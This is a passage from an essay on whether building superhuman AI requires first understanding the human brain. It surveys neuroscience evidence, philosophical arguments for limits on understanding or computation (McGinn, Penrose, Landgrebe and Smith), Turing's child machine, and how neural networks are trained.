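Modules reduce the work even if each is different, and reduce it much further if many are copies, as Kurzweil believed they are in the cortex and the cerebellum. In his reply to Allen, excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he added that even the connections between the cortex's pattern-recognition mechanisms contain massive redundancy.

Surveys of cell types give him partial support. In 2023, Zizhen Yao, Hongkui Zeng and colleagues sorted about 4 million mouse brain cells by their active genes and found some 5,300 groups. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues did the same with more than 3 million cell nuclei from human brains and found about 3,300. The two teams sampled and sorted their cells differently, so the totals are not strictly comparable. Still, the human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse's, and the surveys show no similar increase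 in types. On average, each human type would have some 26 million neurons. The fruit fly's brain is much closer to Allen and Greaves's description. Its 140,000 neurons have been sorted into more than 8,000 types, using a finer classification that also considers their shapes and connections, so each type has fewer than twenty neurons on average.

Diversity is also uneven within a brain, and much of it is in old, deep regions such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which regulate hunger, temperature and breathing. The LessWrong post *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* estimates that these two regions contain hundreds or low thousands of small, idiosyncratic cell groups. For example, an inborn connection between two of these groups probably makes a malnourished animal burn less energy to keep warm. Allen and Greaves seem to be right that evolution fitted individual circuits in these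 regions to individual jobs. But an engineer who wants to build a system that is good at mathematics can probably leave out most of these circuits.

The cortex is more uniform. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared two distant areas of the mouse cortex and found nearly all types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other neurons, in both. But most types of excitatory neuron, which include the cells that send signals to distant regions, occurred in only one.

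If areas of the cortex share the same parts, they may also share the same methods. In *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) ask whether the regular structure of the cortex implies that a single algorithm works on many different inputs. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets in which surgery soon after birth had redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The hearing cortex developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, although their arrangement was less orderly. This suggests that the two areas learn in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence about areas that handle language or planning.

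The cortex has remained hard to explain despite its uniform anatomy. In a 2024 article, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta describes how neuroscientists have long dealt with the brain's complexity by simplifying, often following the example of physics. In the standard account of the visual cortex, for example, neurons respond to simple features such as edges, and later stages combine these into shapes. The Allen Institute (2019) tested this account by recording nearly 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual system, and more than 90 percent of those in the visual cortex did not behave as the account predicts. Koch, by then the institute's president, said that he and his colleagues had believed in the simple principles "in all the textbooks".

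This is probably the best example of the complexity brake, because closer study refuted the textbook explanation without providing another. The right explanation need not be more complicated, though. The textbook account came largely from recordings of a few cells at a time, often in anesthetized animals. A different theory might fit most of the 60,000 neurons with no more assumptions, but nobody has found one yet.

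Cell surveys have the same ambiguity. A 2015 study catalogued about 2,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and tested more than 11,000 possible connections between pairs. Williams's *Cortical Census* reports that the study revealed new types of inhibitory neuron and unfamiliar patterns of local wiring. Each new type adds to what researchers must explain, but a pattern that holds for every pair of cells of two given types lets them replace thousands of separate facts with one.

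Kurzweil's evidence is strongest for the cerebellum, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* warns against treating it as a guide to the cerebrum, the larger part of the brain that includes the cortex. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so it could be true that most of the brain is repetitive because of the cerebellum alone. But people born without a cerebellum can still talk and reason, though usually with impairments.

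### Harder steps and slower progress

Even if Allen and Greaves are right that each step toward understanding the brain is harder than the last, their forecast also depends on how fast research is advancing and how much is left to understand. As AI Impacts objected, they measured neither. Without those measurements, slow progress and a large amount of remaining work don't rule out success by a given date.

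Linden pointed out that the yearly doublings Kurzweil cites, including in a letter to Commentary, measure data rather than insight. At Econlib (2009), Kling asked engineers to name milestones for reverse-engineering the brain, and said he would probably bet against them. Without milestones, he wrote, somebody could still be saying in a thousand years that it can be done. It would be fair to ask Allen and Greaves for milestones too, since without them nobody could show that the complexity brake had failed.

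Progress does not have to slow as the steps get harder, because the number of researchers and the power of their tools can also grow. Suppose the first step takes one researcher a year and each later step takes twice as much work as the one before. The tenth step would take a single researcher 512 years. But if research capacity doubles every year, each step takes one year, and progress is steady. If difficulty rises more gently, so that the steps take one, two, three and four years of work, and so on, the same growth in capacity doubles the number of completed steps about every two years. Progress then accelerates, as Kurzweil says, even though each step is harder than the last, as Allen and Greaves say. Research slows only if difficulty grows faster than capacity, and economists who have measured research productivity in other fields have had to track both.

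Allen and Greaves expected the brake to slow AI research as well. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam worked out how rising difficulty might affect Good's intelligence explosion. He supposed the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a 19 percent improvement, and the gains would keep shrinking until the last machine was about twice as intelligent as the first.

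Each gain in this model is the square root of the one before, so the result follows from the assumption. In another version of the passage, quoted by the essayist Gwern, the first machine can only build one 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Both versions use the square root of two, about 1.4, but the first multiplies the machine's intelligence by it and the second multiplies the human team's. Neither version allows for machines that work longer on the next design, run in more copies or have better equipment. If these resources grow fast enough, the gains need not shrink. Naam's calculation shows that an intelligence explosion is not automatic, but to predict that one will fizzle he would have to know how difficulty actually rises.

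Allen and Greaves's view of discovery also makes their own forecast less certain. If great breakthroughs do not arrive when people predict them, one could come in 2030 as well as in 2130. They named powerful new theories as one of the two things that would govern the pace of research, and such a theory can simplify a subject. Before Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the chemical elements in a table in 1869, chemists knew of more than sixty but had little idea how they were related. The table let him predict the properties of elements not yet found. Brain science may never have a discovery like that, but we cannot tell from the complexity brake whether one will come before the end of the century.

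## Arguments that the mind cannot be understood or modelled at all

Allen and Greaves expected brain science to be slow, but they thought scientists should one day reach the end of the brain's complexity. Others think the obstacle is permanent. Noam Chomsky and Colin McGinn argue that human minds may be unable to grasp some truths about themselves. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue that no computer can do everything a human mathematician can. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can build a working computer model of the brain. Someone could accept one of these conclusions and reject the others, because it might be possible to understand the brain without being able to imitate it on a computer, or the reverse.

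### Whether a mind can understand itself

According to a well-known saying, if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced this saying to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938.

The saying rests on a single premise, that a brain can only understand things simpler than itself. If that is true, no creature can understand its own brain, but the saying gives no reason to believe the premise. A weaker claim is true, that no brain could store a complete record of its own state, synapse by synapse, and still have memory left to use it. But understanding rarely requires a complete record, and some systems can even describe themselves completely, as a short program does when it prints its own source code.

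In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Chomsky (2014) argues that humans, like other organisms, probably cannot answer some questions. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to have limits for the same reason. Rats, for example, cannot learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however much training they receive, because they lack the concept. Chomsky calls the questions humans cannot answer "mysteries" and those within our reach "problems". In an interview, Landau and Chomsky's *Part 5* (2020), he said he first drew this distinction in print in a 1976 essay.

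What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Chomsky thinks a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries simple and wonder why we could not solve them. He regards the existence of such limits as a truism, and it is hard to disagree. But supposing that mysteries exist does not identify any of them, as the philosopher Pierre Jacob points out in his review of Chomsky's 2016 book *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*

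Chomsky's main candidate for a mystery is the ordinary use of language. People constantly produce new sentences that suit their circumstances but are not caused by them. He suspects that this is a mystery but does not claim to know it, only that nobody understands it much better today than a Spanish physician did some 500 years ago. If he is right, the mystery concerns how people think and act, not just experience.

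A limit on human understanding might still not stop an engineer. Chomsky notes that people lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match them by using instruments. His favorite historical example is Isaac Newton, who thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space and never found out how gravity does it. In Chomsky's account, scientists eventually stopped expecting to understand the world itself and settled for theories they could understand. Those theories were enough to predict the orbits of planets and, later, to send spacecraft to them.

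### McGinn's cognitive closure

McGinn, a British philosopher, used Chomsky's distinction to argue that one particular question is a mystery. In 1989, McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. He argued that humans are closed to whatever it is about the brain that explains consciousness:

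1. Brains produce consciousness without any miracle, so some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must explain it.
2. People could find P only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience will not reveal P, because introspection does not show how experience depends on the brain.
4. Looking at the brain will not reveal P either. The senses show objects and processes arranged in space, and McGinn thinks nothing of that kind could make it intelligible that a brain has experiences.
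5. Scientists can infer things they cannot see, as they did with molecules, but they infer only what they need to explain their observations. Observations of the brain are physical and never include experience itself, so no inference from them will lead to P.

He concluded that P exists and that people can never grasp it. Even descendants with much bigger frontal lobes and far greater intelligence could not grasp it if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection, as we do.

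As McGinn states it, the argument does not apply to information processing, which is the part of the mind that matters for a singularity. He thought consciousness was probably a fairly simple biological fact, since it appeared early in evolution and is common among animals. He thought it was hard to explain because of the type of problem it is, not the size. People were doing better, in his view, at understanding language and complex movements, although these are more complicated. His fifth step implies that brain science can succeed everywhere else. If everything physical has a physical explanation, as he says, then there is one for how a brain turns a spoken question into a spoken answer, and nothing in the argument implies that people cannot find it.

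McGinn did try to extend the argument to thoughts. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor in the London Review of Books, describes McGinn's claim that thoughts cannot be fully explained without explaining consciousness. A visual experience, for instance, presents objects as having certain shapes and colors, and McGinn holds that this presentation is part of what having the experience is like. A complete theory of how the mind represents the world would therefore have to include a theory of consciousness, which McGinn thinks people cannot have.

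This worried Fodor but did not convince him. He said that we understand how a mechanism can compute, because we build computers, and that most cognitive scientists think mental processes are rational because they are computations. Their research had done remarkably well while ignoring consciousness. He also asked what a "complete" explanation would be and whether any exist. That question matters here because an account of planning that left out what planning feels like would be incomplete in McGinn's sense, but could still be all an engineer needs to build a machine that plans.

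McGinn has also criticised how neuroscientists describe the brain. In a review of a later book by Kurzweil, quoted in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (Piippo, 2013), he complains that even sober textbooks describe parts of the brain as processing information, as if this were as uncontroversial as the brain's chemistry. If he is right, neuroscientists should find another description of what neurons do, but the new description would not change what neurons do or make a machine that did the same any less capable.

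### Replies from Dennett and Boudry

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought McGinn had reached his verdict without looking at the science. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) agreed that some things might always be beyond human understanding, and that our "naked brains" could not grasp long division, let alone calculus. But people do much of this work with pencil and paper, and now with computers, so anyone looking for the limits of human thought has to consider what people can do with those tools.

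Dennett was also unimpressed by the comparison with monkeys. A monkey cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it cannot understand the question either, so it isn't baffled. People do understand the questions about consciousness, so Dennett asked for a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question but can never understand the answer. McGinn had mentioned human children, who can often see a problem before they can solve it. But children grow up, so they are not an example of closure.

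Dennett thought language was the most important tool of all. Most animals have only what their own brains can work out, whereas a person can use the results of other people's thinking, including that of people long dead. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) called the argument from other species "pseudo-biological" because it leaves out language, the biological fact that most distinguishes our species. Jacob makes a related objection to Chomsky, who supposes that people have an inborn faculty for science much like their inborn faculty for grammar. Children pick up grammar without lessons, but science depends on teaching, cooperation and public disagreement.

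Chomsky's answer to claims of this sort is that something can grow forever and still have limits. There are infinitely many English sentences, for example, but none of them is in Greek. Similarly, more books and bigger teams might produce endless new theories of the kinds that humans can form without ever producing the one they need. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that language guarantees success, but it does not show that the theory of the brain is out of reach.

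Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) give the fullest version of this reply in *The end of science?*. They distinguish having an accurate theory of some part of the world from grasping that theory intuitively, which Chomsky and McGinn tend to conflate. Mathematicians can calculate the number of edges and faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, though probably none of them can picture one. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict experiments extremely accurately, yet Richard Feynman, one of the best of them, said that nobody understood it. Vlerick and Boudry had drawn much the same distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). The distinction weakens McGinn's case because much of his evidence is the bewilderment people feel when they think about the brain and consciousness, and people have also felt bewildered by theories that turned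 out to be correct.

Boudry and colleagues also argue that understanding can be collective. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientists involved understand it together. Boudry and colleagues then imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, because they had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. The anthropologists would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since. Anyone who declares a problem permanently insoluble should therefore have to show that no combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented yet, would bring people closer to solving it, and McGinn does not come near to showing this.

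They do not promise that progress will be quick. If there is a limit to human knowledge, they expect it to make each further step harder, but none impossible. Allen and Greaves say something similar about the brain. So the reply gives good grounds for rejecting a permanent barrier, but leaves open whether people will understand the brain this century or much later.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

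Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, and Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argue that mathematicians can see truths that no computer can establish, and that the human mind therefore does not work like a computer. Lucas published the argument in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

These arguments rely on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a computer could check every step of a proof. It is consistent if nobody can use it to prove both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in the system.

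He did this by constructing a statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". Suppose G did have a proof. The system can check proofs, so it would also prove that G has one. That is the opposite of G, so the system would be inconsistent. Therefore, if the system is consistent, G has no proof. That is what G states, so G is true.

Lucas applied Gödel's theorem to machines. A computer that does mathematics follows fixed rules, so everything it can prove belongs to some formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a statement G that the computer cannot prove, but a human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that no computer can be a complete model of a human mind, because a human can do something that any proposed computer cannot. Adding G to the computer's axioms would not help, because the enlarged system would have its own unprovable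 statement.

Penrose preferred a version about computer programs. Some programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will never finish, because the sum of two even numbers is always even. Suppose that a program A contains every method that mathematicians have for establishing that a program runs forever, and that each program has a number. When A receives the numbers n and m, it stops if it has established that program n runs forever on input m.

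If A is given the same number twice, it depends on only one number, so it is itself one of the numbered programs, say program k. If that number is also k, A is examining program k running on input k, which is the computation A itself is carrying out. If A stopped, it would have established that this computation never stops, and it would be wrong. So if A never makes mistakes, the computation runs forever and A cannot establish that it does, although we just have. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not rely on any program that they could know to be free of mistakes.

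Most critics think both versions of the argument fail at the condition that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that if a system is consistent, its G is true. A computer can prove that conditional statement too, within the same system. To assert G itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper was in print.

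Mathematicians have good reason to believe that a small system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, is consistent. The argument needs much more, because its system would have to contain all the reasoning a human mathematician is capable of. No one has written such a system down, and no one who read it could be sure that it contained no contradiction. Excellent logicians have been wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him in a letter that those laws contradicted one another.

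In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that, without the assumption, people may not be machines, or they may be machines that cannot find out exactly which program they run. Gödel was similarly cautious. He was inclined to think that the mind surpasses any machine, but he accepted that his theorem allowed for a machine equal to human mathematical intuition, provided that nobody could prove that the two were equal.

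Lucas replied that people are not inconsistent in the way that a faulty formal system is. In standard logic, anyone who accepts a contradiction can derive every statement, including that 1 + 1 = 3. People who notice that they have contradicted themselves go back and correct the mistake. A computer can also be programmed to do this, by treating its conclusions as provisional and withdrawing some when they clash. Alan Turing had already pointed out in a 1947 lecture that theorems of this kind do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

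In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to close the gap. Suppose I discover that a certain program captures all my reasoning. I trust my reasoning, so I conclude that the program makes no mistakes, and I accept its statement G. But the program cannot prove G, so it does not capture all my reasoning. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, replied in 1995 that assuming I know my reasoning is free of mistakes is enough to produce a contradiction, whether or not I am a computer. If he is right, the contradiction gives us a reason to be less certain that our reasoning is free of mistakes, and leaves open whether we are computers.

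Penrose accepts that if his argument is right, the brain must do something no computer can, and that known physics cannot explain how. He proposed that the explanation lies in an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity, and with the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff he suggested that the relevant effects occur in microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their shape. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states this requires would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a warm brain, whereas neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything, which is ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated that the states could last up to about 10⁻⁴ seconds. Even if their figure is better, nobody has shown that neurons compute with such states, let alone that they compute something a computer cannot.

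### The claim that no computable model can capture a brain

Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their first premise is that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, made up of the brain and the rest of the central nervous system. Their second is that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that allows them to operate inside a computer. This core argument, which does not need any new physics, is unchanged in the second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025).

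Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts affect each other in many ways at once, its behavior depends on its history and surroundings, and the patterns of interaction themselves change. They hold that no one can write equations for such a system that stay accurate. The planets, by contrast, obey the same few laws century after century, so astronomers can write equations for their motion and solve them well enough.

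They think machine learning does not solve this problem. A neural network finds patterns in a sample of past data, and its results are reliable only if new data resemble the sample. This works for recognizing handwritten digits, because people keep writing them in much the same way. But a conversation can go in any direction, and the meaning of a remark depends on everything said before it, so they think no sample of past conversations can represent future ones.

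The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis said in 2013 that the brain is not computable and that no engineer could reproduce it, because its most important features come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. He compared it to the stock market, which nobody can predict. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel added that neurons generate continuously varying electric and magnetic fields that in turn affect the neurons, and that a digital computer cannot reproduce this because it works in discrete steps.

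The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper, *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*, that living things have an ability that cannot be a computation. A living thing has to pick out for itself, from a world without labels, what matters to its survival. An algorithm can start work only on a problem that somebody has defined, so in their view picking out what matters has to come before any computation. Jaeger thinks AI systems only mimic this ability. If he is right, that is important for the theory of life, but a singularity would need only good mimicry. A machine that takes a vague request from its user, works out which facts are relevant and designs a better machine would speed up progress whether or not it cared about anything.

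### Predicting a brain and building one

Nicolelis's comparison with the stock market confuses predicting a particular system with building another of the same general kind. Nobody can predict next month's share prices, but economists run artificial markets on computers, with simulated traders and with booms and crashes that no one planned, even though these markets do not follow the real one day by day.

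In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing granted that a digital computer could not predict exactly what a continuous machine such as the brain would do, since a tiny difference in a signal could make a large difference to the result. But he thought it could give the right sort of answer. A continuous calculating machine asked for the value of pi might reply with 3.13 or 3.15, depending on small disturbances inside it. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two apart.

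Chalmers gave a more general form of the reply in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Real brains are noisy, so no important mental process can depend on getting a quantity right to the hundredth decimal place. A model accurate to within the noise might not do what a given brain does next, but it would do something that the brain could have done. A neuron's voltage typically fluctuates at random by a tenth of a millivolt or more. A 16-bit number covering the neuron's whole range of about 100 millivolts distinguishes steps of less than two thousandths of a millivolt, so the discreteness of digital computers is unlikely to prevent them from modelling the mind.

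This refutes the step from "unpredictable" to "impossible to build", which is most of Nicolelis's case. It is less effective against Landgrebe and Smith, who can reply that a programmer needs the right equations even to build something of the same kind, and that there are none for a brain. Nobody has equations for a whole brain yet, but Landgrebe and Smith sometimes claim less than a proof that nobody ever can. In the University at Buffalo's press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. An obstacle that new mathematics could remove is a gap in what people know, however large, and not a proven limit like Gödel's theorem, which will survive any revolution in mathematics.

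The argument also needs an unstated premise, that computers can equal human intelligence only by modeling the brain. A horse is a complex system too, but engineers built tractors that could pull harder than one without having a mathematical model of it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that intelligence is different because the world it deals with is also complex and changing. But people deal with the same world, and they too learn from a limited sample of the past. Landgrebe and Smith would still need to explain why such learning can work for people but not for machines.

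### The predictions and the results

Landgrebe and Smith's book was well regarded by readers looking for this kind of argument. The 2023 reviewer for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length technical case against imminent, world-ending AI and chose theirs. Their argument also has the merit that they drew checkable conclusions from it.

In a 2019 paper, *There Is No General AI*, Landgrebe and Smith argued that for mathematical reasons nobody could program a machine to master the variety of human dialogue, and that computers therefore could not pass the Turing test. They allowed for success only in highly restricted settings. But GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute version of the test, in which judges could talk about whatever they liked. By December 2026, people routinely held long, open-ended conversations with language models.

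Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that five minutes is short, and that a model which talks well may still lack a will or intentions of its own. But they predicted that machines would not master dialogue, because it is too varied and changeable for any computable model. Language models are computable, and engineers trained them on samples of past text, the method Landgrebe and Smith expected to fail. So either human dialogue is not a complex system in their sense, or a computer can handle such a system well enough without an exact model of it. Either conclusion damages their argument, because dialogue was their main example of what a computer could not do.

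A second prediction has done better so far. The University at Buffalo's press release contrasted the book with Elon Musk's 2020 forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, and predicted that this would not happen by 2025 or ever. At the end of 2025, AI systems were better than most people at many intellectual tasks and worse at others, so Musk's forecast had not clearly come true. This is only weak evidence that AI will never surpass human intelligence, because someone who thought human-level AI was merely difficult would also have expected Musk's forecast to fail.

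### Which arguments would block a singularity

If Chomsky's suspicion or McGinn's argument were correct, people might never explain how they use language or why a brain has experiences, and Kurzweil's promise that we will fully understand human thinking would fail. A singularity could still come about by any route that does not depend on such understanding, just as human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it.

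Lucas and Penrose's argument would limit computers but not human understanding. Penrose hopes that better physics will one day explain the mind. If he is right, an emulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would lack something that the brain has. It isn't obvious that this would prevent Good's intelligence explosion. The theorem implies that a machine cannot prove certain mathematical statements, such as its own G, and nobody has shown that designing a better chip or learning method depends on proving them. Penrose would say that people use the same non-computable insight whenever they understand anything, but Gödel's theorem does not support that further claim. He also allows that engineers might build an intelligent device that was not a computer, if it used the same physics as the brain.

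Of these arguments, only Landgrebe and Smith's would, if sound, directly block a singularity brought about by computers, because it concludes that no computer will ever equal human intelligence. It would rule out whole brain emulation as well as AI built from scratch, leaving only something like Vinge's biological route, in which people improve their own brains. Events have also counted against this argument more than against the others, because computers have learned to do what Landgrebe and Smith used as an example of what computers could not do.

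## The case that machine intelligence needs no understanding of the mind

Engineers did not need a theory of how people converse to build language models that can pass for people in conversation. This counts against Allen and Greaves's premise that a singularity requires a scientific understanding of human cognition. If the premise is false, slow progress in brain science need not delay a singularity, which could happen even if the mind is never fully understood.

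### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. It kept the variations that helped animals survive and reproduce, and after more than half a billion years of nervous systems there were people. Chalmers gave the careful version of this argument in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010):

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
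2. If evolution can produce it, people can produce it in machines within centuries.
3. So they will, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban stops them.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Chalmers defends this step by pointing out that evolution has no foresight, whereas people can use their intelligence to produce human-level intelligence much faster. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

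A machine as intelligent as a person would not yet set off a singularity. To explain how machines could go beyond that level, Chalmers introduced the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence without requiring anyone to understand it, but it isn't extendible, because parents cannot refine the process to produce geniuses. Training a machine probably is extendible, because anyone with a learning method that reaches human level can train for longer, build a larger machine or improve the method.

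One weakness of the precedent is that evolution had enormous resources that engineers lack, so they need a shortcut. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to replay a billion years of the evolution of nervous systems in one year. Even the lower figure is about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over the year, more than ten trillion times the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, according to outside estimates.

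Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised the other weakness in 2012. Intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion, so we can infer little from our own existence about how hard it was to evolve. Other animals are better evidence. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and the octopus's last common ancestor with us was probably a worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Problem-solving at that level seems to have evolved more than once, but only one surviving lineage went on to develop language and science, so those later steps could still have been a fluke.

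### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing guessed that a program able to play his imitation game well would take up about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so at that rate sixty programmers would need fifty years, provided they discarded none of their work. He thought a faster method was desirable and proposed one.

Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The machine's design corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the design correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. He expected the process to be faster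 than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a mutation that will cure it. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments to make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done.

Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behavior to some extent. He did teach one child machine a few things, but he admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

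### How engineers train a network

An artificial neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing negative totals with zero. Large language models have billions of weights, in some cases more than a trillion. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. The training program then repeats the same few steps:

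1. It feeds the network a passage of text, and the network calculates a probability for every word that might come next.
2. It measures the error. If the network gave the actual next word a probability p, the error is −ln p. A probability of 1 percent gives an error of 4.6, and a probability of 50 percent gives 0.7.
3. It works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. A method called backpropagation does this for all the weights in one pass.
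4. It moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to more text.

The program replaces each weight w with w − η(∂E/∂w), where E is the error and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 1 and multiplies the input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the output is 2, and the error, measured as the square of the difference, is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so with η at 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8. The next output is 3.6 and the error falls to 5.8. After another step the weight is 2.28 and the error is about 2.1, and further steps bring the weight close to 3. The programmer supplied the examples and the rule for changing the weight, but did not supply the value 3.

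Anyone can see what a network with one weight has learned, but nobody can read the procedure off the numbers when there are billions. Still, predicting the next line of a physics solution takes something like knowledge of physics, so training, which adjusts the weights to reduce errors, favors weights that carry such knowledge. Engineers then train the model further using scores that people or other programs give its answers, much as Turing proposed to use rewards and punishments.

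OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI of this kind is "grown more than designed". He says it results, roughly, from repeating a simple optimization step many times on a vast amount of computing power. He compares studying the result to neuroscience, because researchers find small mechanisms inside a network but cannot fully describe how the whole network works.

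In Marr's terms, engineers state the problem and supply the hardware, and training finds the procedure. Nobody can state the problem of general intelligence exactly, so engineers gave language models a substitute that can be stated exactly, which is to predict the next word. Doing this well turned out to require a network to acquire many other abilities.

Engineers know which network designs train reliably, which data help and how to spread the work over thousands of chips. But this knowledge is about training, and it has gaps. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how a network generalizes from its training to new situations, and that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who planned them.

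### What brain science contributed

Neuroscience did supply some of the ideas behind neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a simple unit that fires when its inputs reach a threshold, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described how such units could learn by adjusting their weights. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to a similar edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network based on this arrangement in 1980. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten zip codes in 1989, and a much larger network of this kind won the 2012 image-recognition contest that started the present AI boom.

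The textbook account of the visual cortex failed for most of the neurons that the Allen Institute recorded there in mice. The account was still useful to engineers, because layers of simple detectors are a good way to recognize images whether or not a mouse's brain works that way. This precedent counts against the view that engineers need a correct theory of the brain first.

Learning from reward has a similar history. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' studies of animal conditioning when they developed programs that learn from the difference between predicted and actual reward. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used this idea from computer science to explain the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys, which fire much as the difference would predict.

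Other essential parts of today's AI draw little on the brain. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that real neurons were unlikely to use backpropagation, because they would have to send detailed error signals backward along their output fibers. Google researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 to improve machine translation. So Kurzweil's guarded remark that methods inspired by biology can speed up AI was right. Allen and Greaves needed the much stronger claim that AI must wait for a deep theory of cognition, but engineers got this far with a few findings, mostly decades old.

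### Learning from human writing

One objection is that language models do depend on the human mind, because they learn from things people wrote. On this view, engineers have derived intelligence from billions of pages written by people whose minds nobody has explained, rather than building it from scratch.

This is largely true, and it weakens the comparison with evolution, which had no examples to copy. But it doesn't make the premise true. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and engineers can likewise use the products of human thought without a theory of how people think. People do this too, as Dennett pointed out when he called language our most important tool.

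The more serious objection is that a machine that only imitates people might never surpass them, and an intelligence explosion requires machines that do. But an imitator can sometimes outperform the people it learns from. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Different weak players make different mistakes, so a network that chooses the moves most of them favor avoids many of their individual blunders.

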